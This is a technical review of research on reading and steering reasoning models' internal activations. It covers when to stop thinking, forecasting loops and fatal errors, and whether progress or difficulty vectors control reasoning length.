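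Brown and colleagues ran a better test. They measured the probability of the end-of-thinking token at paragraph breaks and before words such as "Wait", where stopping would be natural. They then compared points in different traces after the same number of tokens, so that differences in token count could not affect the results. The table shows how well each score identified answers that were correct and would stay correct.

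| Score | AUROC at equal token counts | Only among answers currently right |
|---|---|---|
| Token count | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| End token, original model | 0.507 | 0.495 |
| End token, after light training | 0.807 | 0.695 |
| End token, after stronger training | 0.818 | 0.706 |

In the original Qwen3-4B, the probability that controls stopping was almost unrelated to whether a correct answer would last. This is direct evidence that the model does not use such information to determine when to stop, although it comes from one small model on mathematics problems.

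Brown and colleagues changed this by training on only 1,000 traces from 50 problems. They raised the token's probability wherever the answer had settled, lowered it at earlier points, and kept the model's other predictions close to the original. With the lighter training, Qwen3-4B used 40% fewer tokens on competition mathematics and lost half a point of accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it used only 13% fewer tokens.

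Such rapid learning suggests that the activations already contained much of what the model needed. However, a separate network that read the frozen model's activations and learned from the same labels reached 90.5% accuracy with 4,038 tokens, compared with 94.4% and about 2,900 for the trained model. The training may therefore have created part of the signal.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, answer their title's question with yes. They kept several candidate traces going at once and continued those with the highest average log-probability per token,

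Φ = (1/k) Σᵢ log π(yᵢ)

where π(yᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token i of the k tokens so far. In these traces, the end-of-thinking token ranked first among the candidates when it appeared. On 100 competition problems, the search reached 92% accuracy with 2,213 tokens of reasoning, while ordinary sampling from the same distilled model reached 84% with 3,126.

The search shows that short, correct traces exist and that the model assigns them high probability. Because the search selects traces by comparing them, it doesn't show that a model partway through an ordinary trace has any sign that it should stop. Brown and colleagues found no such sign in the end-of-thinking token's probability in ordinary traces. Huang and colleagues themselves found that this probability can be low even where a good short trace should end, which is why ordinary sampling misses those traces.

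Forcibly inserting the end-of-thinking token doesn't always stop the reasoning either. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted it wherever one of two early-exit rules indicated that the answer was ready. The models sometimes kept reasoning where the answer should have been, then wrote a second end-of-thinking token. This happened in 1–3% of cases on average for two of the models, 16–28% for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 23–34% for QwQ-32B. In the DeepSeek model's detailed results, it never happened after the model had ended its reasoning by itself, and it was most common when the early exit had cut off nearly all of the reasoning.

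The extra text was longer when the exit had removed more reasoning, and it contained most of the "Wait"s. Koh and colleagues could largely prevent the extra text by making later tokens attend more to the inserted token. On competition mathematics, doing so lowered the accuracy of the DeepSeek model's affected answers from 91.9% to 79.8%, which suggests that the model still had useful reasoning to do when the exit rule classified these answers as ready.

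### From a readable answer to a finished one

An answer probe tested just before a model writes its conclusion could score well by detecting the next word rather than a decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out that a model about to write the name of a candidate answer must have the information needed to write it. They gave Qwen3.5-4B artificial problems with several possible answers and fitted two probes at the token just before the model first mentioned a wrong one. The probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time, while the probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance.

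This doesn't explain away the early readings on multiple-choice questions. When Han and colleagues used an attention probe like Boppana's with Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, the final answer was much easier to read than the next option the model would mention, and it was readable even before the model had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it was detecting the answer the model would give, not just which option was correct. The model, task and type of probe all differed from the first experiment, so Han and colleagues can't tell which difference reversed the result.

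A settled answer can also be wrong. Brown and colleagues count an answer as settled whenever it stops changing, since more reasoning then uses tokens without correcting it. That definition is sensible for saving compute, but it doesn't show that the answer is correct. High confidence doesn't guarantee correctness either. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models are overconfident, particularly in wrong answers, and become more so as they reason for longer.

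Nor does a readable, correct answer mean that the work is finished. Suppose an answer is right with probability q, and a check would fix a wrong answer with probability d and spoil a right one with probability s. The check changes expected accuracy by

(1 − q)d − qs

If q is 0.9, d is 0.5 and s is zero, the check adds 5 points of accuracy even though it leaves the answer unchanged 95% of the time. If it also changes one in 18 right answers to a wrong one, that gain disappears. A correctness probe estimates only q, so a model or an operator can't use it alone to decide whether the next check is worth making.

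Probes for whether the answer will change come closer to measuring the right quantity, but their training labels come from single finished traces. In such a trace, a check that finds no error looks useless, even if it could have caught one. Scalena and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that the text after the boundary is useless to the model. Sampling several continuations at each cut would give better labels, by counting how often more reasoning corrects the answer and how often it makes a correct answer wrong.

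## Warning signs before loops, stalls and fatal errors

Probes that detect whether a model has settled on an answer are of little use while it is still far from one. Its reasoning may then loop, stall, or contain an error from which it never recovers. An early warning would leave time to stop the trace or restart it from an earlier point. Activations can improve on warnings based on the text only if they show the problem before the text does.

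### How loops begin

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems meant to make models loop, with 100 problems for each of seven tasks. Three tasks require long exact arithmetic, such as working out a square root to hundreds of digits. The other four require keeping track of many steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks.

The researchers distinguish numerical loops, which repeat a string of digits for more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, which repeat whole sentences. Numerical loops were common in every kind of model, but statement loops occurred mainly in reasoning models. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell into statement loops on 45% of LoopBench problems, while ordinary chat models did so on at most 3%. Newer reasoning models were less prone to them, and the rate for Qwen3-32B was about 4%.

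Loops also depend on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. The DeepSeek model's rate of statement loops was 61% at a temperature of 0.1 and 4% at a temperature of 1.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg et al., 2025) gives one explanation for looping. Suppose that at some point in the training examples, the reasoning moves forward with probability 0.7 and returns to earlier steps with probability 0.3. Moving forward means choosing the right one of five possible steps, which the model hasn't learned to distinguish, so it gives each a probability of 0.14. Going back keeps its probability of 0.3 and becomes the most probable choice. In general, each of n indistinguishable steps gets (1 − p)/n, while going back keeps its probability p. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, the model in this example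 will go back every time. Once text starts to repeat, the probability the model gives to continuing the repetition also grows.

In one of their examples of a loop, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to pair letters into two-letter words. It worked out several times, in different wording, that each word is a pair of letters in alphabetical order, and only later got stuck repeating one statement.

Duan and colleagues found the same sequence in activations. They averaged the last-layer activations over each sentence and grouped the sentences into 200 clusters by similarity. In the individual looping traces they plotted, the model was already cycling through the same few clusters before any sentence repeated word for word. They call this semantic circularity, but don't report how often it precedes word-for-word repetition.

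This circling is also partly visible in the text. One cluster included the sentences "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem", which a reader would recognise as signs of trouble. In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal traces, words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually common just before repetition began. The activations therefore change before verbatim repetition, but not necessarily before a reader could notice a problem in the text.

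Traces can also loop without repeating a sentence. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examined failed attempts at AIME problems by a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In 48% of the failed attempts with ordinary sampling and 83% of those with greedy decoding, the model repeatedly returned to a starting point it had already rejected.

### Detecting a loop that has started

Loops are easy to detect once they are under way. Duan and colleagues trained linear classifiers that separated looping from normal text with AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000. With each repetition, the activations at the same words become more alike, until they are nearly identical.

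In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a similar classifier on activations at paragraph breaks. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.95 and 0.99 in seven of eight settings, and 0.80 on AIME problems with ordinary sampling. They used it to cut off repetitive text and prompt the model to finish. With greedy decoding on GPQA-Diamond, this reduced the model's average output from 12,974 tokens to 6,027, while accuracy fell from 45% to 42%.

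Xie and colleagues describe models trapped in such loops as "self-aware". The classifier doesn't establish this, because repeated text produces similar activations whether or not the model separately represents being stuck.

They also say that models are unlikely to escape a loop on their own, which is true mainly of greedy decoding. On AIME problems, with greedy decoding, 82% of the paragraphs that the 7-billion-parameter model wrote after a loop began were repetitive, compared with 14% with ordinary sampling. An operator who stops every trace at the first sign of repetition would therefore cut off some that would soon have left the loop.

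### A running total of warning scores

Duan and colleagues used CUSUM (cumulative sum) to forecast statement loops. This standard method detects a change in a stream of measurements by adding up small deviations that would mean little on their own.

The method first averages each sentence's last-layer activations and feeds the result to the linear classifier that separates looping from normal text. The classifier's output is the sentence's score, xᵢ. The classifier was not trained to recognize the run-up to a loop, so it can give a warning only if the run-up already resembles a loop.

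The method then updates a running total,

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

where r is the average score in normal traces. The total rises when a sentence scores above r and falls when it scores below, but never drops below zero. The alarm goes off when S stays above a threshold h for p sentences in a row.

In this made-up example, r = −1, h = 4 and p = 3.

| Sentence | Score x | x − r | Running total S | Sentences in a row above 4 |
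|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 3, alarm |

The small rise at sentence 2 disappears at sentence 3. From sentence 4 onwards, the scores together set off the alarm, although none is extreme on its own.

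The test used at least 50 looping and 50 normal traces from LoopBench for each of eight models. The last two columns are averages over only the loops that the method caught before they began.

| Model | Loops caught early | False alarms on normal traces | Sentences of warning | Tokens of warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74% | 24% | 44 | 1,664 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 76% | 34% | 46 | 1,872 |
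| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 76% | 28% | 49 | 1,865 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72% | 30% | 37 | 1,306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 30% | 45 | 1,815 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 32% | 51 | 1,751 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 74% | 28% | 41 | 1,421 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 72% | 26% | 42 | 1,456 |

In most models, the method predicts about three-quarters of loops, roughly 40 sentences in advance. This is far less accurate than detecting loops already under way, although the score comes from the same kind of classifier. False alarms rose to between 40% and 62% when the method did not require the total to stay high for several sentences.

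About a quarter to a third of the normal traces in the test set off false alarms, which is surprising given how the researchers describe setting the threshold. They multiplied the highest total in a separate set of normal traces by at least 1.2, so none of those traces could have set off the alarm. The threshold evidently didn't work well on new traces.

The test also lacks baselines that would show what the activations add. A rule that always raises the alarm at sentence 100 would catch every loop that starts later, and a count of "Wait" and "But" might catch others. Problem difficulty could also help predict loops, and activations carry a good deal of information about difficulty from the start. Pipis and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding looped on 51% of hard AIME problems and 13% of easy ones.

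Acting on the warning seems to help a little. Duan and colleagues inserted an instruction to conclude and give the answer, either at the early alarm or after three repetitions. The smallest DeepSeek model ended its reasoning within 4,000 tokens in 88% of cases with the instruction at the early alarm, and in 80% with it after three repetitions. They did not measure whether the answers were right.

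### Alarms before and after the onset

In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) tested loop forecasting more strictly. They used three ordinary chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts. Another language model marked where each loop began, and people checked its labels in the test data. The researchers set each alarm's threshold in advance so that the alarm would go off in at most 5% of normal responses.

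One study trained linear probes to respond from 256 tokens before the onset of a loop. In the Apertus model, probes at every layer separated looping responses from normal ones with an AUROC above 0.96. But the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as large a share of the 256 tokens before the loop as the probe at the worst layer. The AUROC doesn't reflect this difference because it is computed from each response's highest score, which usually comes deep inside the loop. Even a rule that flagged only the last token of any response that hit the length limit had an almost perfect AUROC, though it could never warn of a loop in advance.

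In Apertus and Llama, most first alarms came before the loop, and the median alarm was 137 to 232 tokens early. In Mistral, most came after the loop had started. Alarms based on simple measures of text repetition or of the model's confidence in its next token gave warning hardly more often than random alarms.

This is the best evidence that activations can show a coming loop before those simple measures detect it in the text. A classifier trained on the text might do better than those measures. The models were also not reasoning models. The warning was much shorter than the 1,300 to 1,900 tokens that Duan and colleagues reported, perhaps partly because their alarm was allowed to go off far more often.

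### Do activations move less in a stall?

In a stalled trace, the model keeps producing new sentences without getting closer to an answer. If activations reflect the state of the reasoning, they might change less from one sentence to the next during a stall.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, compared useful with removable reasoning in 4,780 traces that reached the right answer. An editing model marked the sentences at the end of each trace that could go without losing the reasoning behind the answer. The researchers then measured the distance between activations at the ends of successive sentences,

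Dₜ = ‖hₜ − hₜ₋₁‖

and how much of that movement pointed towards the activation at the end of the trace. They call the second quantity forward progress. A step at right angles to that direction makes no forward progress, however long it is.

| Average per sentence | Useful reasoning | Removable reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | 44.92 | 21.91 |
| Movement per token | 2.83 | 1.65 |
| Forward progress | 20.50 | 10.79 |

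Movement was lower in the removable part in 79% of traces and higher in 16%. But sentence by sentence, the two groups overlapped substantially, and many sentences in both showed almost no movement per token. He and colleagues therefore warn against using this measure to decide which sentences to delete.

The measure has other problems as a warning sign. The removable part always comes after the useful part, so movement might simply decline towards the end of any trace. Calculating forward progress requires the final activation, which doesn't exist while the model is still writing. The activations came from a separate model reading the finished traces, so they reflect the text more than the internal state of the model that wrote it. Continuing to reason after the answer is also a different problem from getting stuck before reaching one.

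Other measurements show that more movement isn't always a good sign. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) measured how far activations moved on average from token to token, giving more weight to the layers that changed them most. In reasoning models, this movement was usually larger in correct responses than in wrong ones, and in one model they confirmed that this held among responses of similar length. But in *Tracing the Traces* (2025), wrong responses often had more cumulative movement, while correct ones had a larger net change from start to end. Total movement therefore can't distinguish a productive search from an unproductive one.

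*Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (2026) looks at sudden jumps in activations instead. It reports that these jumps coincide with changes in reasoning mode, and calls them a robust indicator of failures well before they appear in the text. But a useful change of approach could also produce a jump, so a jump alone doesn't indicate trouble. None of these measures has yet forecast a stall in a running trace at a fixed false-alarm rate.

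### The step after which a trace cannot recover

A trace can also fail because of a single mistake. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes can find that mistake in traces from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They sampled 144,000 traces from each model on hard math problems and split each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens. For wrong traces, they sampled 8 or 16 rollouts from the problem and from about every second step.

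Let Vₜ be the chance that a continuation from step t ends in the right answer, which they estimated by the share of rollouts that succeeded. The best reachable value is the highest such chance at that step or any later one:

V*ₜ = max Vₛ over s ≥ t

The fatal step, which the researchers call the PIT step, is the first step where V* is 0.1 or lower. Here is an invented trace with eight rollouts at each point.

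| Step | Rollouts that succeed | V | V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The fatal step is step 8. All the rollouts from step 4 failed, but the trace could still recover at step 6.

This gives three types of failure. In a *capability gap*, V* is already 0.1 or lower at step 0, before any reasoning. In a *near miss*, the trace's own answer is wrong, but V* is still above 0.1 at the end. A trace with a fatal step becomes unrecoverable partway through.

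The researchers trained a probe, a small transformer that read activations from two layers at each step, to predict whether a trace's final answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models. Predictions from eleven features of the text, such as the frequency of backtracking, scored 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The improvement was real but smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for concluding that a probe uses information in the activations.

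They counted a wrong trace as missed if, at its last step, the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Type of failure | Share of the 8B model's wrong traces | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Fatal step | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 9% | 49% | 47% |

The high miss rates are partly due to the 50% cutoff. About 83% of the 8B model's traces were right, so a well-calibrated probe with limited information will give even most wrong traces a better than 50% chance of being right. The difference between types of failure is more informative. Near misses, the most recoverable failures, were the easiest to detect. The 8B probe missed traces with a fatal step about 12 percentage points more often than near misses, even after controlling for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the chance of success at the start.

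This ordering depends on how the probe is trained. In the 8B model, the correctness probe scored a random trace with a fatal step above a random near miss 76% of the time. A second probe, which read the same activations but was trained on rollout success rates in the incorrect traces, did so 40% of the time. The probes' training also differed in other ways, so the labels may not fully explain the gap. Either way, the first probe's ordering doesn't show how the model itself distinguishes its failures.

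The one modest success was a classifier that separated capability gaps from traces with a fatal step. Its AUROC was 0.72 in the 8B model, compared with 0.67 for the best predictor that didn't use activations. The classifier used the output of a transcoder, which breaks part of a layer's computation into a very large number of features. It needed a complete wrong trace, so it could help diagnose failures but not warn of them.

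### Locating the fatal step

Subhnil and colleagues then tested whether probes could locate the fatal step to within two steps. They compared the probes with a rule that always chose the same fraction of the trace's length. This baseline is strong because fatal steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B.

For the 4B model, they trained a probe on the fatal steps themselves and gave it the whole finished trace. It found 46.3% of fatal steps, compared with 46.9% for the length rule, and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. For the 8B model, they tested only a probe trained on rollout success rates, which found 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the length rule. Averaging five of the 4B probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one training scheme, but under another the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

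A probe that reads only the trace so far also has the same limit as forecasts of length, because the label can depend on text the model hasn't yet sampled. In the invented trace, step 4 would have been the fatal step if the model hadn't recovered at step 6. The researchers state formally that a function of the first t steps can equal V*ₜ exactly only if V*ₜ is the same for every possible continuation.

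This argument doesn't explain their results. They didn't measure how much V* varies, and the probe trained on fatal steps read complete traces, so it wasn't limited in this way. They suspect noisy labels instead. If eight rollouts were independent and each had a 25% chance of success, all eight would fail about one time in ten. Each rollout was also limited to 4,096 tokens, while the original traces could run to about 16,000, so some traces labelled unrecoverable may only have needed more tokens. Because of an indexing problem, the activation meant to represent the last step came from an earlier step in about half of the traces. The activations may therefore contain information about the fatal step that these probes missed.

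### Why loops are easier to forecast

Before a loop, a model often produces dozens of similar, hesitant sentences, which gives CUSUM many small deviations to add up. A fatal error, by contrast, can be one wrong sign in an otherwise normal paragraph. If the model processes that sign as correct, its activations may contain nothing unusual there. In the 8B model, the correctness probe's estimate was only half a percentage point lower at the fatal step than at other steps in similar positions, and in the 4B model there was no detectable difference.

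The tests were also unequal. Anyone can check where a sentence starts to repeat, but locating the fatal step depends on a few rollouts. Duan and colleagues counted any alarm before the onset as a success, however early it came. Their typical warning came about 1,600 tokens ahead, or four steps of 400 tokens, which would have been a miss under Subhnil and colleagues' rule. Duan and colleagues also used greedy decoding, under which the text so far determines the rest of the trace. The study of fatal errors used ordinary sampling, where chance limits how accurate any forecast can be.

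These differences make loops look more predictable than they would be in everyday use. They probably don't account for the whole contrast, because De Negri and colleagues used ordinary sampling and a strict limit on false alarms, and their probes still raised alarms before most loops in two of three models. A fairer test of fatal errors would use the same rules. It would count an alarm as a success if it came at any time before the fatal step, and would compare the probe with an alarm based on length alone.

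## Interventions that lengthen or shorten reasoning

Decoding a model's progress or remaining length with a probe does not show whether the model uses that information. Steering along the probe's direction usually lengthens or shortens the reasoning, but it can do so for reasons unrelated to progress, for example by making the word "Wait" less likely.

### Faster answers under a token limit

Eisenstadt and colleagues added their progress vector θ to the last-layer activation as the model reasoned, expecting that raising the progress reading would make it finish sooner. They tested a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 420 competition problems from a standard subset of MATH, with three token limits. They also tried a prompt that asked for a concise answer. In the table, steering uses α = 100, and the number of wrong answers is the number given minus the number correct.

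| Method | Correct, 512 tokens | Wrong | Correct, 1,024 tokens | Wrong | Correct, 2,048 tokens | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 36 | 2 | 154 | 2 | 278 | 2 |
| Steering | 100 | 6 | 201 | 12 | 284 | 12 |
| Concise prompt | 53 | 6 | 211 | 3 | 316 | 5 |
| Prompt and steering | 148 | 12 | 256 | 34 | 300 | 37 |

With a 512-token limit, steering raised the number of correct answers from 36 to 100. This is mostly a gain in speed, since the unsteered model reached an answer within the limit on only 38 problems. With a 2,048-token limit, steering added only six correct answers, and the concise prompt did much better without changing the activations.

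Steering raised the error rate from 1.3% to 5.6% at 1,024 tokens and from 0.7% to 4.1% at 2,048 tokens. Eisenstadt and colleagues say that the extra correct answers came without a higher error rate, which is true at 512 tokens, where about 5% of answers were wrong without steering and 6% with it. Some of the increase at the larger limits could be because the steered model got as far as answering harder problems. But at 2,048 tokens, steering added a net total of only 16 answers, six correct and ten wrong. Steering a model that already had the concise prompt produced 16 fewer correct answers and 32 more wrong ones.

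The smaller, 8-billion-parameter model also improved under tight limits, from 6 correct answers to 26 at 512 tokens, but at 2,048 tokens it fell from 112 to 102. Steering left the number of responses it finished unchanged at 273. The correct-answer counts understate the smaller model's ability because it often didn't put its answer in the required format.

Average length fell as α rose from 0 to 100. The researchers conclude that the vector is an active control signal in the model's computation. They plot no negative values of α, so the results don't show whether subtracting the vector makes the model reason longer.

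### The same push on every word

Eisenstadt and colleagues deliberately added the vector after all the attention layers. This way it affects the choice of the next token but leaves alone the stored vectors that later tokens read. It also means that no later part of the network could consult a changed progress estimate. All that remains is to normalise the activation and compare it with a fixed output vector for each token in the vocabulary. The score of token k is

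z_k = u_k·(g ⊙ h) / s(h)

where u_k is the token's output vector, g is a fixed set of scaling factors applied to each dimension, and s(h) is the overall size of the activation. With h′ = h + αθ, the score becomes

z′_k = [s(h) / s(h′)] z_k + [α / s(h′)] b_k, where b_k = u_k·(g ⊙ θ)

The term b_k doesn't depend on the problem, the text so far or the stage of the reasoning, so each word gets the same bonus or penalty at every step, apart from the effect of normalisation. Normalisation makes all the bonuses and penalties larger at some tokens than at others, but doesn't change which words the vector favours. It also rescales the original scores, much as a change of temperature would.

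A fixed bias like this can shorten reasoning a great deal without improving the model's estimate of its progress. Suppose that each time a model reaches an answer, it writes "Wait" with probability 0.8 and otherwise concludes, and that each recheck takes 200 tokens. The expected number of rechecks equals the odds of writing "Wait", which are 0.8/0.2 = 4, so rechecking takes 800 tokens on average. Subtracting 1 from the score of "Wait" divides those odds by e, about 2.72, which reduces the average to 1.47 rechecks, or 294 tokens.

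A progress vector could contain such a bias because last-layer activations largely determine the next word, so a probe fitted to them can learn which words are common early and late in a trace. Adding the probe's weights would then favour the late words. The printed examples fit this explanation. All four unsteered traces open with "Okay, so", while three of the four steered ones go straight to the problem, with openings such as "To compute" and "To solve". Liu and colleagues had already shown, by editing the first token, that such an opening can shorten a trace without steering.

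Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested fixed biases directly in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*. They learned one number for each token in the vocabulary and added the same numbers at every step, looking for biases that shortened answers to competition problems without lowering accuracy. Average length fell from 941 tokens to 864 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 316 to 299 in Gemma-2-9B, but stayed at 1,018 in Qwen3-4B. Qwen's answers hardly varied in length, which suggests that most hit a length limit that would hide any effect.

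Penalties on particular words work in reasoning models too. The method in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) makes "wait", "hmm" and similar words so unlikely that the model almost never writes them. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that a penalty on such words saved tokens with little loss of accuracy at any of MATH's five difficulty levels. It also reports that inserting a single "wait" made the word about 100 times more likely over the next 20 positions, which shows how a small bias can build up.

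In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a steering vector that improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance on mathematics. At the last layer, the vector mainly made the model open with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt gave about three-quarters of the same gain in accuracy. They measured accuracy, not length, but the progress vector could also work largely through one word.

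The reductions of 5–8% that Cohen and colleagues achieved are smaller than some that Eisenstadt and colleagues report. The larger reductions don't support the stronger interpretation, because adding a constant vector of any size at that point is algebraically a bias on word choice. The experiment shows that the progress vector favours words that lead to shorter reasoning, but it can't show that the model keeps a progress estimate and uses it to decide when to stop.

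### Adding and subtracting difficulty

Sheng and colleagues steered at every layer and token, so the altered activations could affect later tokens through attention. Their steering vector was the average of the four difficulty vectors they had found at the end of the prompt, multiplied by a strength λ between −0.2 and 0.2.

On mathematics problems, subtracting the vector generally shortened the reasoning and adding it lengthened the reasoning, while the final answer stayed about the same length. The researchers take this to mean that the vector controls the planned amount of reasoning. But making the model more or less likely to produce "Wait" or the end-of-thinking token would also change the length of the reasoning and leave the answer's length about the same, since final answers seldom contain either.

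With a moderate positive push, accuracy averaged over three sets of mathematics problems rose by 0.5 to 2.4 points in five models. The largest gain on any one set was 5.8 points, or 14 more correct attempts out of 240, for a 14-billion-parameter model on AIME problems. Stronger pushes didn't always help, so the gains may partly come from choosing a strength that happened to work.

Results on GPQA-Diamond show more of what can go wrong. Each cell gives the average number of reasoning tokens and the accuracy.

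| Model | λ = −0.2 | No steering | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022; 5.7% | 6,998; 33.9% | 8,380; 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886; 15.4% | 6,366; 50.8% | 5,137; 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 266; 17.4% | 5,881; 55.8% | 7,274; 54.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490; 48.4% | 8,088; 60.6% | 9,863; 55.9% |

After the strongest subtraction of the vector, three models scored well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that they often failed to give a usable answer. Their very short traces are therefore partly a sign of damage. A weaker subtraction (−0.05) shortened the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's reasoning by 20% but also lowered its accuracy by 11 points. In the 14-billion-parameter model, adding the vector shortened the reasoning, the opposite of what the researchers' account predicts. On easy questions, the researchers could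 remove many tokens without losing accuracy.

Part of the effect comes through the end-of-thinking token. Subtracting the vector raised this token's score and adding it lowered the score, and these changes were much larger than for randomly chosen tokens. To test whether this could explain the whole effect, Sheng and colleagues multiplied the token's score by a constant in otherwise normal runs. Multiplying by 0.8 produced traces of 7,000 to 16,000 tokens, with accuracy close to zero. Multiplying by 2 changed little in four of five models. In the fifth, a 7-billion-parameter model, reasoning shrank to 1,013 tokens but the final answers grew from 386 tokens to 5,795. The researchers conclude that the change in the token's score results from planning rather than causing it.

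Multiplication is a poor test of that, because only the differences between scores affect what a model writes. Adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the effect of multiplying one of them by 0.8. If the end-of-thinking token has a score of 30 at the point where the model would normally stop, multiplying it by 0.8 subtracts 6 and lowers the odds of stopping by a factor of about 400. A fairer test would change that token's score by a small constant, up or down, and compare the resulting lengths with those from steering.

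Opening words could explain some of the effect here as well. Sheng and colleagues report how steering affected four words associated with reflective reasoning. At λ = −0.2, the figure for "Alright" fell by 0.20, while the figure for "Wait" changed by less than a ten-millionth. In one of their examples, the unsteered trace opens with "Okay, so" and is 2,253 tokens long, while the steered trace opens with "First" and is much shorter. Starting both traces with the same word would show how much of the difference comes from the vector's later effects.

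### Steering one layer at a time

Merzouk and colleagues steered a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems. They took the part of their remaining-length probe that read that layer, scaled it to unit length, and added α times the resulting vector at every position. The table gives the average answer length in tokens. Answers could not exceed 1,024 tokens.

| α | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 |
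|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 44 | 318 | 111 |
| −8 | 22 | 58 | 155 |
| −4 | 145 | 166 | 213 |
| 0 | 232 | 230 | 227 |
| +4 | 202 | 798 | 240 |
| +8 | 862 | 1,023 | 283 |
| +12 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 741 |

At layer 24, answer length rises steadily from 155 tokens at α = −8 to 283 at α = 8. Few answers in this range reach the length limit, and the unsteered model still assigns the text fairly high probability. Steering at the other layers has erratic effects. With α = 4, adding the vector at layer 8 shortens answers, while adding it at layer 16 sends two-thirds of them to the limit. Merzouk and colleagues chose layer 24 and its range after seeing these results, so the smooth pattern needs to be replicated on another model or set of problems. The other layers may behave erratically because the probe read all the layers together, so its weights for one layer needn't form a good length direction by themselves.

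The researchers didn't measure whether the steered answers were correct. The probability that the unsteered model assigns to the text is only a rough check on quality, because repetitive text is easy to predict. At layer 8 with α = 12, every answer ran to the length limit, yet the text scored better on this measure than the text at layer 24 with α = −8.

Llama-3.1-8B has more attention layers after layer 24, so the change can affect later tokens, and the algebra that applies to Eisenstadt and colleagues' experiment doesn't apply here, though a looser form of the objection does. Sinii and colleagues found that the effect of a vector added at an early layer drifts as it passes through the network but becomes more uniform across tokens again by the last layer. They also found that vectors added at different layers, except the last, shifted the output in similar directions. A vector added in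 the middle of the network could therefore end up favoring certain words by a roughly constant amount. Merzouk and colleagues could check this by measuring the average change in word scores at α = 8, applying only that change as a fixed bias, and seeing how much of the extra length remains.

They also point out that they ran no random-direction control. Eisenstadt and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues don't report one either. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), a study of how models track hidden states, includes such a control, adding a random direction at the same strength at each position. Merzouk and colleagues note that the opposite effects of positive and negative α at layer 24 are consistent with a specific length direction. This is weak evidence, because a small push along almost any direction will change the score of the end-of-sequence token,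 and the reverse push will change it the opposite way. Showing that the effect is specific would require the length direction to have a larger effect than nearly all of a large sample of random directions.

Changing the length of reasoning by steering along a direction wouldn't show that the direction represents length. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) describes methods that shorten reasoning using the difference in mean activations between reflective steps and steps that carry out a calculation. Those methods don't use progress labels or token counts.

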